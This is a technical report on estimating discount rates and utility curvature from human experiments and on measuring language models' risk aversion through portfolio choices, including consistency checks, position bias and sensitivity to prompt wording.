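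- $100 in one year is as good as $120 in two years, so δ = (100/120)^(1−r).

Dividing the second result by the third gives β = 0.96^(1−r). The table shows what the two time choices imply at different values of r.

| r | δ | ρ | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.833 | 20% | 0.96 |
| 0.24 | 0.871 | 15% | 0.97 |
| 0.74 | 0.954 | 5% | 0.99 |

Correcting for curvature moves β towards 1 but never past it, so in this model curvature can exaggerate present bias but cannot create it.

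The estimate of β is also sensitive to small changes in the indifference points. If the third point were $125 instead of $120, β would be exactly 1, so a price list with $5 steps could barely detect the bias. Abbring and colleagues find a similar weakness in simulated data from a three-period model, where they can estimate the product βδ precisely but not β and δ separately. They recommend building studies around preference reversals, like the switch between $100 and $110 in the opening section.

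Curvature cancels out if the experimenter holds the two amounts fixed and varies the wait. The chooser above will wait one year to turn $100 now into $125. If the $100 is a year away, she will wait about 14.7 months beyond that date for the same increase. That figure is the same for every r in the table because the ratio of the utility of $125 to that of $100 is the same in both choices. The longer acceptable wait reveals present bias, but estimating the level of β or δ requires a further measurement.

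Some studies use a front-end delay to keep out present bias. Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, set every sooner payment seven days ahead to avoid any effect of immediacy and to make both payments equally inconvenient to collect.

### Background consumption

So far the chooser has valued each payment as if it were all she had. This causes trouble when r is 1 or more, because the utility of receiving nothing is then minus infinity. Many economists instead assume that she adds the payment to some background consumption ω. She then compares u(ω+100) now and u(ω) in a year with u(ω) now and u(ω+125) in a year. Indifference gives

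1+ρ = [u(ω+125) − u(ω)] / [u(ω+100) − u(ω)]

When ω is large, the payments cover only a short, nearly straight stretch of the utility curve. The ratio then approaches 125/100 for any fixed r, and the correction disappears, as Cohen and colleagues show. The second and third columns of the table give the resulting discount rates.

| ω | ρ if r = 0.24 | ρ if r = 0.74 | r refitted to the $40 gamble | ρ with refitted r |
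|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 18% | 6% | 0.24 | 18% |
| $10 | 20% | 12% | 0.38 | 18% |
| $100 | 23% | 19% | 1.17 | 16% |
| $1,000 | 25% | 24% | 8.6 | 15% |

The last two columns include the same ω in the gamble too. A chooser with $1,000 in the background who values a 50% chance of $100 at only $40 must have a very curved utility function. Once r is refitted, the discount rate falls slightly as ω grows, instead of returning to 25%. The correction vanishes only if r stays fixed, for example when the analyst takes r from a study that assumed ω = 0 and then adds a large ω to the time choices.

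Larger gambles can show which row is right. With r = 0.24 and ω = 0, a 50% chance of $10,000 is worth $4,000. With r = 8.6 and ω = $1,000, the same gamble is worth about $96, which is implausibly low. Because the stakes offered to a language model are hypothetical, researchers can ask about both small and large gambles at no extra cost and estimate ω along with r.

When ω is above zero, the return a chooser requires for waiting also depends on the stakes. With ω = $100, r = 0.24 and ρ = 23%, the chooser requires a yearly return of 23% on $1, 25% on $100 and 30% on $10,000. People usually do the opposite and accept a lower return on larger sums, a pattern known as the magnitude effect. If a language model did the same, exponential discounting with a fixed ω and an r above 0 could not explain it.

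### What ω could mean for a model with no wealth

For people, ω represents a real quantity, though researchers have to guess its size. In their analysis of the Danish data, Apesteguia and colleagues follow the original study in using 118 kroner a day, then about $30. A language model has no bank balance and buys nothing, so it has no such figure.

The analyst can set ω to zero, on the view that the model evaluates only the amounts in the prompt. Alternatively, the analyst can state in the prompt the wealth or spending of the person for whom the model is choosing, use that figure as ω, and check whether changing it changes the choices as the formula predicts. A third option is to treat ω as a free parameter, but then it only describes how curvature changes with the size of the payments. Reporting ρ for several values of ω would at least show how much ρ depends on this choice.

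A described person's income can also change over time. Cohen and colleagues note that this can make an exponential discounter appear to reverse her preferences. Suppose ω is $100 now and $200 from next year on, with r = 0.24, δ = 0.9 and no present bias. She finds $100 now as good as $128 in a year, but $100 in one year as good as $112 in two. An analyst who assumed linear utility would estimate β at 0.88, but the extra money is worth more to her this year because she is poorer. A prompt about a student who is about to start a well-paid job could produce the same pattern.

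All these calculations assume that the chooser spends each payment when it arrives. Nearly 90% of the papers in Cohen and colleagues' literature search made this assumption or did not model the alternative. In standard theory, someone with savings or credit would spread the spending over time, so a $100 windfall at age 20 would raise her spending by about $5 a year. If she could borrow and lend at the same interest rate, she would take whichever payment was worth more at that rate, and her choices would reflect that rate rather than her patience.

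A language model cannot borrow, but it may have learned from its training text to compare payments at a market interest rate. If it starts choosing the later payment at 5% interest because that is a typical bank rate, correcting for utility curvature with r = 0.24 lowers the estimate to 3.8%, which no longer matches the bank rate and does not measure impatience either.

### Whether gambles measure the right curvature

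The correction also assumes that the same utility function applies to gambles and to choices between payments at different dates. Andersen and colleagues relied on this assumption when they combined the two kinds of choice in their study of Danish adults. But choices between gambles measure how much a chooser dislikes unequal amounts across possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. The time formula depends on how much she dislikes unequal amounts across dates, when every payment in a series will arrive. Discounted expected utility, the standard model that combines expected utility with discounted utility, assumes that these two dislikes are equally strong.

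Call the curvature across dates r_T. The correct formula is then

(1+ρ)^t = (y/x)^(1−r_T)

and the r from gambles is useful only if it is close to r_T. If r_T is zero, the uncorrected 25% in the running example was right and the corrected 18% is too low. If r_T is larger than 0.24, even 18% is too high.

Part of the gap could come from probability weighting, which doesn't affect a choice between two certain payments. As the opening section showed, an α of 0.88 and a decision weight of 0.45 on an even chance also explain the $40. If that α also applies to choices across dates, the discount rate is 22%.

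Andreoni and Sprenger test a different implication of the standard model. If a sooner and a later payment each arrive with some probability, halving both probabilities halves the expected benefit of moving money to either date, so it should not change how a chooser divides a budget between them. In their experiment with 80 students, 85% violated this prediction when they compared certain payments with risky ones, but choices came close to the model when every payment was risky. Andreoni and Sprenger conclude that people may have a direct preference for certainty, which could look like present bias if a payment today seems certain and a later one does not.

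One way to measure r_T without gambles is to offer payments on two dates at once, such as $50 now plus $62.50 in a year. For a chooser who needs $125 in a year to give up $100 now, this bundle is worth $100 now if her utility is linear. If r_T is 0.24 and ω is zero, it is worth about $125 now, because she benefits from spreading the money out. With the same r_T and ω at $100, it is worth only about $105, so the test measures r_T only for a given ω.

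The same arithmetic casts doubt on combining substantial curvature with ω = 0. A chooser with both would value $50 today and $50 tomorrow at nearly $125 today, although the total is only $100 and half of it comes later. Few people would value the payments that highly, which suggests that either r_T is close to zero or they do not treat each day's payment in isolation. A researcher can ask a language model to value the same pair of payments before correcting its discount rate.

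If no such measurement is available, the gamble-based correction can still give a range. When r_T lies between zero and the r from gambles, and ω is zero, the discount rate in the running example is between 18% and 25%. Some comparisons don't require knowing r_T. Suppose that, to give up $100 now, a model requires $125 in a year under one prompt and $150 under another. The second logarithmic discount rate is then 1.8 times the first for any r_T below 1, provided that the change of prompt has not altered the curvature.

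## Experiments with people that measure risk and time preferences together

An experiment that measures discount rates also has to measure utility curvature, which economists do in two main ways. One adds lottery choices to the usual choices between payments on different dates. The other lets people divide a sum of money between two dates and infers curvature from the split. A researcher could give either task to a language model, but the two tasks yield very different values of r in people.

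### The double price list

Andersen and colleagues gave both kinds of price list to a representative sample of 253 Danish adults. Each person completed four lists of lotteries and six lists of dated payments, with up to ten choices per list. The probabilities changed from row to row in the lottery lists, and the amount of the later payment changed from row to row in the payment lists. The delay differed between payment lists.

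The analysis gives each option a value U. For a lottery, U is the expected utility of the prizes, each added to background consumption ω. For a choice between x at the sooner date and y after a further t years, the values are

U_sooner = u(ω+x) + δ^t u(ω)

U_later = u(ω) + δ^t u(ω+y)

The probability of choosing option A over option B is then

P(A) = U_A^κ / (U_A^κ + U_B^κ)

This is the logit rule from the opening section applied to the logarithm of utility. The scale κ takes one value for lotteries, κ_R, and another for dated payments, κ_T. The joint log-likelihood adds up both kinds of choice:

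ln L = Σ_lotteries ln P(choice; r, κ_R) + Σ_payments ln P(choice; r, ρ, κ_T)

The discount rate ρ appears only in the second sum, while r appears in both. The payment choices alone can barely separate ρ from r, so the lottery choices largely determine the estimate of r.

Andersen and colleagues estimated r at 0.74 and ρ at 10.1% a year. Assuming linear utility raised their estimate of ρ to 25.1%. The size of the difference depends on ω. For a one-year wait, the formula in the previous section turns 25.1% into 6% if ω is zero, and into 10.1% if ω is the study's 118 kroner and the sooner payment is 3,000 kroner.

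The lists can't test the assumption that u is the same function in both sums, because each option in a payment list pays on only one of the two dates.

### Splitting money between two dates

In *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, Andreoni and Sprenger (2012) measured utility curvature without lotteries. Their convex time budget lets people split money between an earlier and a later date however they like. A price list makes them take all of it on one date, although someone with curved utility would rather have some on each.

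Let x be the sooner payment, y the later one and G the gross return on waiting, so that G = 1.25 means that each dollar given up at the sooner date adds $1.25 at the later one. The chooser picks x and y to maximise

u(x) + βδ^t u(y), subject to Gx + y = m

where m is the most she could receive by taking everything later. β applies only if the sooner payment comes today. At the best split, she can't gain by moving another dollar. With CRRA utility, giving up a dollar at the sooner date costs her x^(−r) in utility, and the G dollars it adds later are worth βδ^t G y^(−r). Setting these equal gives the tangency condition, so called because the budget line just touches an indifference curve at this point:

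(y/x)^r = βδ^t G

Taking logarithms gives an equation that an analyst can estimate by regression:

ln(y/x) = (1/r) × [ln G + t ln δ + ln β]

If ω is not zero, it is added to both x and y.

The change in the split as the interest rate changes identifies r. When the return on waiting rises from 5% to 11%, the ratio y/x doubles if r is 0.08 but rises by only 8% if r is 0.74, because a chooser with more curvature is more reluctant to make the payments unequal. Once r is known, the level of the split gives δ, and the change in the split when the sooner date moves from today into the future gives β. The table shows splits that a noise-free chooser might make.

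| Sooner date | Wait | Return on waiting | Later payment ÷ sooner payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a week | 70 days | 11% | 1.25 |
| In a week | 70 days | 25% | 2.00 |
| Today | 70 days | 25% | 1.77 |

The first two rows give r = ln(1.25/1.11) / ln(2.00/1.25), or about 0.25. In the second row, 2.00^0.25 is 1.19, so δ^t is 1.19/1.25, or 0.95. This is an annual discount rate of about 30%. Comparing the last two rows gives β = (1.77/2.00)^0.25, or 0.97.

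Andreoni and Sprenger ran the experiment with 97 students at the University of California, San Diego. In each of 45 budgets, students divided 100 tokens between a sooner and a later payment. The sooner payment came the same day, in one week or in five weeks, and the later one came five, ten or 14 weeks after that. A token was usually worth 20 cents at the later date and between 10 and 20 cents at the sooner one.

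The experimenters tried to make the two payments equally reliable and convenient. All payments, including those due the same day, arrived by cheque in the students' campus mailboxes. Every student also received $5 on each date whatever they chose, so taking all the money at once did not save a trip to the bank. In a survey, 97% said they trusted that the money would come.

Their main estimates, converted to this report's notation, were r = 0.08, ρ = 30% and β = 1.004. Utility was close to linear, with no sign of present bias. Across eight specifications, ρ ranged from 25% to 38% and β from 1.00 to 1.03.

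The estimate of r depended more on the assumptions. With the same estimator, it was 0.10 when ω was zero and 0.29 when ω was $7.05, the students' average daily spending. The value of ω matters because it changes how evenly a given choice spreads spending. If ω is zero, someone who accepts $20 sooner and nothing later shows no wish to smooth her spending. If ω is $200, the same choice means spending $220 on one date and $200 on the other, which is nearly even and therefore consistent with much more curvature.

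The lack of present bias was unusual, since studies often estimate β at around 0.7. Andreoni and Sprenger think the most likely reason is that they made both payments equally safe and convenient. But even the "today" payments arrived some hours after the choice, and people may be less tempted by a cheque than by food, so the result doesn't rule out present bias in other settings.

### Too many corners

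About 70% of the students' choices were at a corner of the budget, with all the money on one date, and 36 of the 97 students never split it. At a corner, the tangency condition becomes an inequality, so the choice only narrows the parameters to a range, as a single row of a price list does. The log ratio in the regression is also undefined when one payment is zero.

Corner choices are common. Gerhardt and Suchy (2024), in *Estimating Preference Parameters from Strictly Concave Budget Restrictions*, list corner shares from earlier studies that range from 23%, in an online study with stakes of about $500, to 88%. They also point out that corners make the estimates depend on which interest rates the experimenter offers. Someone who takes everything sooner at 0% and everything later at 10% must have a δ^t between 0.91 and 1. If the next rate offered had been 15% instead of 10%, the lower limit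 would have been 0.87, and the point estimate would probably have changed too.

Andreoni and Sprenger reply that people with linear utility should choose corners. When they used a regression that treats corners as censored observations, the estimated curvature fell further, to r = 0.02 with ω near zero. The students also did not seem confused, since only eight of 97 ever moved money to the sooner date when the return on waiting rose in the budgets checked for this. By comparison, between 10% and 50% of people switch more than once in standard price lists.

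Linear budgets still can't distinguish linear utility from convex utility (r below zero), because both lead to corners. Gerhardt and Suchy solve this by bending the budget line outwards:

x^(1+z) + (y/G)^(1+z) = (m/G)^(1+z)

With z = 0 this is the linear budget. When z is positive, the first dollars moved away from a corner cost very little, and each further dollar costs more. The tangency condition becomes

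(y/x)^(r+z) = βδ^t G^(1+z)

and it has an interior solution whenever r is above −z. The next table uses the second budget from the worked example, with ρ at 30%, and compares a linear version with one that has z = 1.

| r | Later ÷ sooner, linear budget | Later ÷ sooner, z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | everything later | 2.21 |
| 0 | everything later | 1.49 |
| 0.08 | 8.67 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.37 |
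| 0.74 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

The curved budget separates the first two rows, which the linear budget cannot. But the ratio hardly changes between r = 0 and r = 0.25, because the shape of the budget now provides most of the reason to split the money. A small error in the chosen split therefore causes a large error in the estimate of r.

In two online experiments, Gerhardt and Suchy gave each participant both linear and curved budgets. The curved budgets reduced corner choices by 63% for risk and 87% for time. Individual estimates from the two were highly correlated, and the curved budgets showed that about 9% of participants in the risk experiment were risk seeking. In the risk budgets, participants divide money between two possible outcomes instead of two dates, so a researcher can measure curvature under risk and over time in the same format.

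### Two methods, two curvatures

Andreoni and Sprenger also gave their students three payment lists and two lottery lists of the Holt–Laury type. At first sight, the results support the double price list. Assuming linear utility, the median discount rate from the payment lists was 137%. Correcting for the curvature estimated from the lottery lists lowered it to 33%, close to the 30% from the budgets.

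The individual results are less encouraging. The median curvature estimate, r, was 0.49 in the lotteries and 0.03 in the budgets, and the correlation between a student's two values was 0.07. If lottery curvature explained the high discount rates in the payment lists, students with more of it should have had larger gaps between their list and budget discount factors, but that correlation was close to zero. Budget curvature did predict the gap, with a correlation of 0.74 in the expected direction, though part of this may be mechanical because the same allocations produced both the curvature estimate and the budget discount factor.

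Budget curvature can't explain the size of the gap either. With r = 0.08 and ω at zero, the correction lowers 137% only to 121%, still far above 30%. Something else about choosing from a list must have made the students look less patient than they did when dividing tokens, so the agreement between 33% and 30% could be a coincidence.

Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger (2013), in *On Measuring Time Preferences*, simplified the budgets to a choice among a few splits and again found that the two measures of curvature were uncorrelated. People also split their budgets far less than lottery curvature predicted.

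### One utility function or two

One weakness of these comparisons is that the lotteries were lists of two-way choices while the time tasks were budgets, and people often answer differently when the format changes. Mohammed Abdellaoui and co-authors used more similar tasks. For risk, they asked people for the sure amount they valued as much as a gamble between two prizes. For time, they asked for the amount today that people valued as much as one payment today plus another later. They also found that utility over time was concave but nearly linear. The two tasks still differ, because the sure amount must lie between the two prizes, while the amount today can exceed both payments.

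An experiment with 122 students at the University of Sydney used more similar formats for the risk and time questions. In the lottery list, students chose between a lottery paying $17 or $20 and one paying $1 or $38, with the probability of the higher prize rising from row to row. In the matching time list, they chose between $17 in one week plus $20 later and $1 in one week plus $38 later, with the wait between payments shrinking from 27 weeks to none. Five more time lists used other pairs of payments, always with a 12.5% return on the money postponed.

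Someone with linear utility should switch at the same row in all six time lists. Someone who likes to smooth payments should choose the sooner option more often when it is more balanced than the later one. The students did this, but only slightly. The median student chose the sooner option 13 times out of 20 when it was more balanced and 11.5 times when the later option was more balanced.

The estimate of r was 0.55 under risk and 0.018 over time. Allowing for probability weighting reduced the first figure to 0.21, still more than ten times the second, and the two were again uncorrelated across students. The choice of curvature made an enormous difference to the discount rate:

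| Source of curvature | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| None, linear utility | 0 | 64% |
| Choices between dated payments | 0.018 | 63% |
| Lotteries and one time list, fitted jointly | 0.46 | 6.5% |

The time list used for the last row gave a discount rate of 62% with linear utility. The lowest yearly interest rate the students were offered was about 25%, so the 6.5% estimate is an extrapolation well below that range. When the researcher used each student's estimates to predict every time choice, the joint model predicted 68% correctly, and linear utility fitted to the same single list predicted 84% correctly.

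If people compared the payments at a market interest rate, their utility over time could also look nearly linear, but their estimated discount rates should then be close to market rates. Estimates of 30% or 60% are far too high for that.

The curvature estimated from choices over time depends partly on how the model combines payments. Standard discounted utility values each date separately and adds the results. An alternative applies the utility function to the running total of payments, so a later payment is valued by the utility it adds to the money already received. This version gave r = 0.23 and ρ = 50% for the Sydney choices and fitted them better than the standard model. The lottery curvature was still larger, but the gap was much smaller than the one between 0.55 and 0.018.

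Adding up utilities date by date also wrongly predicts how people choose between gambles that pay on two dates. One coin toss might pay a high amount on both dates or a low amount on both, while another pays high on one date and low on the other, with the coin deciding which. Both give a 50% chance of the high amount on each date, so an additive chooser is indifferent between them whatever her r. In later experiments, Andersen, Harrison and colleagues found that people were averse to the first kind of gamble, in which payments on different dates rise and fall together. They concluded that the additive form does not represent preferences over time properly. This implies that even the framework behind the double price list needs more than one curvature parameter.

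This aversion might also explain part of the difference between certain and risky payments in *Risk Preferences Are Not Time Preferences*, which Andreoni and Sprenger attribute to a preference for certainty. They rule out probability weighting because it would act like a change in the interest rate, which should push the splits in the same direction at every rate offered. But separate random draws decided the two payments, so when each had a 50% chance of arriving, splitting the money raised the chance of getting something to 75%. That would appeal to someone who dislikes losing both payments at once, though it has no value to someone who simply adds up the expected utility of each payment.

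On balance, the evidence is against using lottery curvature to correct people's discount rates for money. Utility is close to linear in three kinds of time task, and the Sydney experiment shows that task format doesn't fully explain the difference from lotteries. For a language model, the question is open until somebody measures both curvatures, because training doesn't guarantee that they are equal or that they differ as people's do.

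### Re-estimating with random parameters

Some of the disagreement could come from the noise model rather than the choices. Apesteguia and colleagues tested this by fitting their random-parameter model to one data set of each kind. In this model, r and the discount rate vary from choice to choice. Their estimated discount rates are continuously compounded, so they are somewhat lower than the equivalent ρ.

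The analysis of the Danish price lists used 202 of the 253 participants. Most of those left out never switched in any lottery list or never switched in any payment list. The mean r was 0.78 and the mean discount rate was 12.5%, both close to the original averages. Two versions of the usual additive-noise model gave similar averages.

The choice of model mattered much more for estimates for individuals. About half of the participants failed to switch in at least one lottery list, and for many of these the additive-noise models produced absurd values of r. The power formula that Andersen and colleagues used also fails when r is above 1, because CRRA utilities are then negative and raising them to a power no longer makes sense. Its estimates of r therefore stop at 1, although a third of the sample had switching points that implied a higher value. With r too low, the model can fit these people's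 payment choices only by overestimating their discount rates. The random-parameter estimates stayed close to what each person's switching points implied.

People were also far from consistent. Roughly half of the variation in r came from differences between lists answered by the same person.

The second data set came from the 80 students who had split money under various risks, not from the 97 in the original budget experiment. The random-parameter model gave a mean r of 0.21 and a mean discount rate of about 34%. An additive-noise logit fitted to the same choices implied convex utility, because 48% of the allocations were at corners and that model can produce so many only if utility is convex. It therefore could not account for the many students who split the money about evenly. In the random-parameter model, r has a standard deviation of 0.75, so about 39% of the draws are below zero and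 lead to corners, while the rest allow interior splits. The mean of 0.21 is therefore better read as an average over very different choices than as a description of a typical one.

Even with better noise modelling, the two designs gave different estimates of r, 0.78 in one and 0.21 in the other, although their samples and stakes also differed. The 0.21 estimate also mixes attitudes to risk and to time, because many of the payments in that design were uncertain. And because the model assumes expected utility, it can't explain why halving both probabilities changed the students' splits.

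### What each design needs

The table compares the designs for a chooser without noise. As in the previous section, r_T is the curvature across dates.

| Design | Identifies | Assumes | Fewest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double price list | r and ρ, plus β if some lists start today | One utility function for risk and time; a value for ω | Three indifference points, each from a whole list |
| Convex time budget | r_T and ρ, plus β if some budgets start today | Additive utility over dates; r_T above zero; a value for ω | Three interior splits |
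| Strictly concave budget | The same, including an r_T of zero or somewhat below | Additive utility over dates; a value for ω; precise choices | Three interior splits |
| Price lists with payments on both dates | r_T and ρ, plus β if the sooner date varies | Additive utility over dates; a value for ω | Two indifference points, or three with β |

Real experiments need many more answers. The Danish participants made up to 100 choices each, the San Diego students 45 allocations, and the Sydney students 60 choices between dated payments. Five menus, which can be price lists or budgets, are enough for Apesteguia and colleagues' random-parameter model only if the analyst knows the exact probability of each choice. With people, estimating these probabilities takes a large sample, but a language model's token probabilities provide them directly if the random-parameter model describes its choices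 well.

The answer format also affects which design suits a language model. The model can answer a price list with a letter, so the logit methods described earlier apply without change. A budget requires a number, which may take several tokens and which the model may round to a familiar figure such as 50. Offering a few labelled splits, as Andreoni, Kuhn and Sprenger did, lets the model answer a budget with a letter too. Giving the model both this menu and a lottery list would show whether r and r_T agree before either is used to correct a discount rate.

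## Risk aversion read from logits in portfolio choices

Buchanan and Foster estimated the quadratic risk coefficient b for twelve models available in June 2026 by having them choose between portfolios with one-letter answers. They read logits from seven open-weight models from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and sampled answers from five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of the models were small or old by then (the GPT-4o version is from August 2024), and all answered without reasoning first.

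### Choosing the menus

Each prompt offers two portfolios for the coming year and gives only their expected returns and standard deviations. Expected returns run from 2% to 18% in steps of one point, and standard deviations from 10% to 55% in steps of five. This gives 170 portfolios and 13,596 possible menus, excluding pairs with the same expected return or the same second moment R.

For the estimation, Buchanan and Foster also removed menus in which one portfolio dominated the other, with a higher return and less risk, because any risk-averse chooser answers those the same way. They then selected 680 menus with a D-optimal algorithm. With Δμ and ΔR as the differences in return and in R, the precision of the two regression slopes depends on the determinant

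D = mean(Δμ²) × mean(ΔR²) − [mean(Δμ × ΔR)]²

which is large when the differences are large and do not move together. The algorithm adds one menu at a time, always the one that raises D the most. Without dominated portfolios, the option with the higher return nearly always has the higher R too, so most menus say little about the two slopes separately. The algorithm therefore favours menus that combine a big difference in return with a small one in R, or the reverse.

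Every menu also appeared in mirrored form, and the regression used the logit gap corrected for position bias. Each closed model answered 400 menus in both orders, 20 times per order, for a total of 16,000 answers. Many of those answers add little information. For example, if κ is 1 and one portfolio is better by five points of utility, the model picks it more than 99% of the time, so all 20 draws will probably be the same.

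### The estimates of b and κ

Buchanan and Foster measure returns in percent, so b is a hundred times smaller than in the earlier examples, which used decimals. The cutoff of 1.7 in the opening section's example becomes 0.017. The table lists their estimates and two of their consistency checks, explained below. A perfect score on either check is 1.

| Model | b | κ | Fit | Identical portfolios | Dominated third option |
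|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.16 | 0.94 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 1.48 | 0.98 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
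| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

The measure of fit is R² for the open-weight models and pseudo-R², a likelihood-based counterpart, for the closed models, so fit cannot be compared between the two groups.

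All twelve estimates of b are positive, meaning that every model was risk averse, and the largest is almost four times the smallest. Suppose a menu offers one portfolio with a 6% return and a 15% spread and another with a 12% return and a 35% spread. The riskier portfolio offers six more points of return and 1,108 more units of R, so a model should prefer it if its b is below 6/1,108, or 0.0054. Gemma 4 is below this cutoff and should choose the riskier portfolio 83% of the time once position bias is removed, while Ministral is above it and should do so 34% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B is also well above the cutoff, but its κ is so low that the predicted share is 46%, and an investor would learn almost nothing about its risk aversion from a single choice.

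*A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice* (Whelan, 2026) derives the same formula, the average return minus a coefficient times R, as an approximation for any smooth risk-averse utility function, with returns measured relative to a safe asset. The coefficient is half the investor's relative risk aversion. With returns in percent, relative risk aversion is therefore about 200b, or between 0.6 and 2.3 for the twelve models. These numbers are not comparable with an r estimated from lotteries with background consumption ω set to zero, because the curvature here applies to the whole portfolio rather than to a single payment.

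### Six checks on consistency

An estimate of b means little if no utility function could produce the choices. Buchanan and Foster therefore ran six checks, and the models did well on the four that concern the ranking of portfolios or the form of the answer:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the labels. It was at least 0.96 for ten models, 0.90 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B.
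- Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk. Every model scored 1.
- Continuity requires the preference to pass through indifference as one portfolio improves gradually from worse to better than another. Every model scored 1 here too.
- Transitivity requires a model that favours a over b and b over c to favour a over c. Eleven models scored at least 0.957.

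Claude 4.5 Haiku is the exception on transitivity. It scored 0.857, although Buchanan and Foster's text gives the minimum as 0.957. At 0.857, about one in seven of its testable triads contained a cycle. Some of these cycles may come from sampling noise, since 25 draws per menu can reverse the apparent preference when the true one is weak.

These scores are easier to achieve than they look. Buchanan and Foster describe the monotonicity result as respect for stochastic dominance, but a higher mean and a lower standard deviation do not guarantee that everyone would prefer a portfolio. As they note, a risk seeker could reasonably choose the other one. The perfect scores show that the models' choices favor a higher mean and a lower standard deviation, which is also what a positive b means. In the transitivity test, a third of the comparisons involved a dominated portfolio, and every open-weight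 model got those right.

The two remaining checks change something that should not affect the choice. The reflexivity, or label invariance, check offers the same portfolio under both labels, and its index is twice the smaller of the two choice shares. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they gave one label at least 95% of the probability on average. Seven of the nine scored below 0.02.

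Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds between two portfolios to stay the same when the prompt adds a third that is worse than both. If the log-odds shift by D, the index is

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

Gemma 4 had the lowest score, 0.122, which corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 logits. A shift that large could turn a 90% preference for one portfolio into a 63% preference for the other. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest score, 0.920, which corresponds to a shift of only 0.16 logits.

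But the index is measured in logits, so it understates the third option's effect on a model whose logits hardly respond to anything. Dividing each shift by κ expresses it in percentage points of return. The third option then shifts Gemma 4 by about 1.8 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 4.2 points, which reverses their order. Across the open-weight models, the shift ranges from 1.8 to about 6.6 points and is largest for Gemma 2. These figures are rough because they come from average scores, but none is small on menus where returns differ by at most 16 points.

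The same dependence appears in tasks unrelated to money. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, had models sort bank customers' messages and other short texts into categories. When they listed all the categories in a prompt and read the label probabilities from a small Qwen model, adding one category typically moved the log-odds between the right answer and its main competing category by 0.7 to 1.1. In a model that scores each category separately, the shift was at most 0.03. The larger shift therefore probably occurs because the whole list is part of the prompt, so any change to the list can alter every option's logit. In a commercial decision model they also tested, the distortion kept growing as the list got longer. A value of b estimated from pairs may therefore not predict what a language model picks from a list of twenty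 funds.

### How far position decides the answer

Mirrored menus remove a label's bonus from the estimate of b, but a user normally sees only one order. Buchanan and Foster's appendix shows position bias between portfolios that differ, which contradicts the argument in their main text that the bias has no economic consequences because it appears only when the portfolios are identical. They counted how often each open-weight model favoured the same label in both versions of a menu, meaning that position determined the choice, not content. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons with a dominated portfolio, but it happened in 14% of ordinary trade-offs between risk and return and in 42% of menus whose two portfolios had equal utility under the fitted formula. On these equal-utility menus, the rate ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

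A wrong choice between nearly equal portfolios loses very little utility under the model's own utility function. Such mistakes are still a problem when inferring the model's risk aversion from a single answer, because the menus that could reveal it are the ones where the model is nearly indifferent.

The bias also varies widely between menus. Qwen 3 8B's score on identical portfolios implies a bonus of about five logits for label A. On the D-optimal menus the average bonus was only 0.3, and on randomly drawn menus it was about 1.0 in favour of B. Mirroring works despite this variation, as explained earlier, but estimating one constant for all menus does not.

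### Other prompts, other menus

Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimation with two other prompts that contained the same numbers. One presents each portfolio as a table row, such as "expected return = 5%; standard deviation = 10%". The other keeps full sentences but changes some words, such as "choose" to "select". They also replaced the D-optimal menus with random ones, and had four models write out their reasoning before answering. The table shows the resulting values of b.

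| Model | Main prompt | Compact table | Reworded sentences | Random menus | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0100 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.00015 | 0.0058 | 0.0096 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0080 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | 0.0051 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | 0.0047 | – |
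| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | 0.0030 | – |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0031 | 0.0039 |

Llama 3.1 8B's b changes the most. With the compact table, it falls by a factor of 60, from the second highest of the seven models to the lowest, and is then only about one and a half standard errors from risk neutrality. By comparison, the highest and lowest b among the twelve models under the main prompt differ by less than a factor of four. Ministral's b drops by more than half under both alternative prompts. On the menu with a cutoff of 0.0054, changing only the wording would reverse the predicted choices of Ministral, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. The other four models would take the riskier portfolio under all three prompts, and the estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 8B never change by more than a fifth.

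The usual diagnostics would not have revealed Llama's instability. R² is 0.89 under both the main prompt and the compact table, and transitivity is 0.994 under one and 1.000 under the other. The model ranks portfolios consistently within each prompt, but the two rankings imply different preferences. The standard errors don't reveal this kind of instability either, because they account for a different draw of menus but not for a change of wording. Ministral's standard error is 0.0003 under the main prompt, while rewording the prompt moves the estimate by 0.0070.

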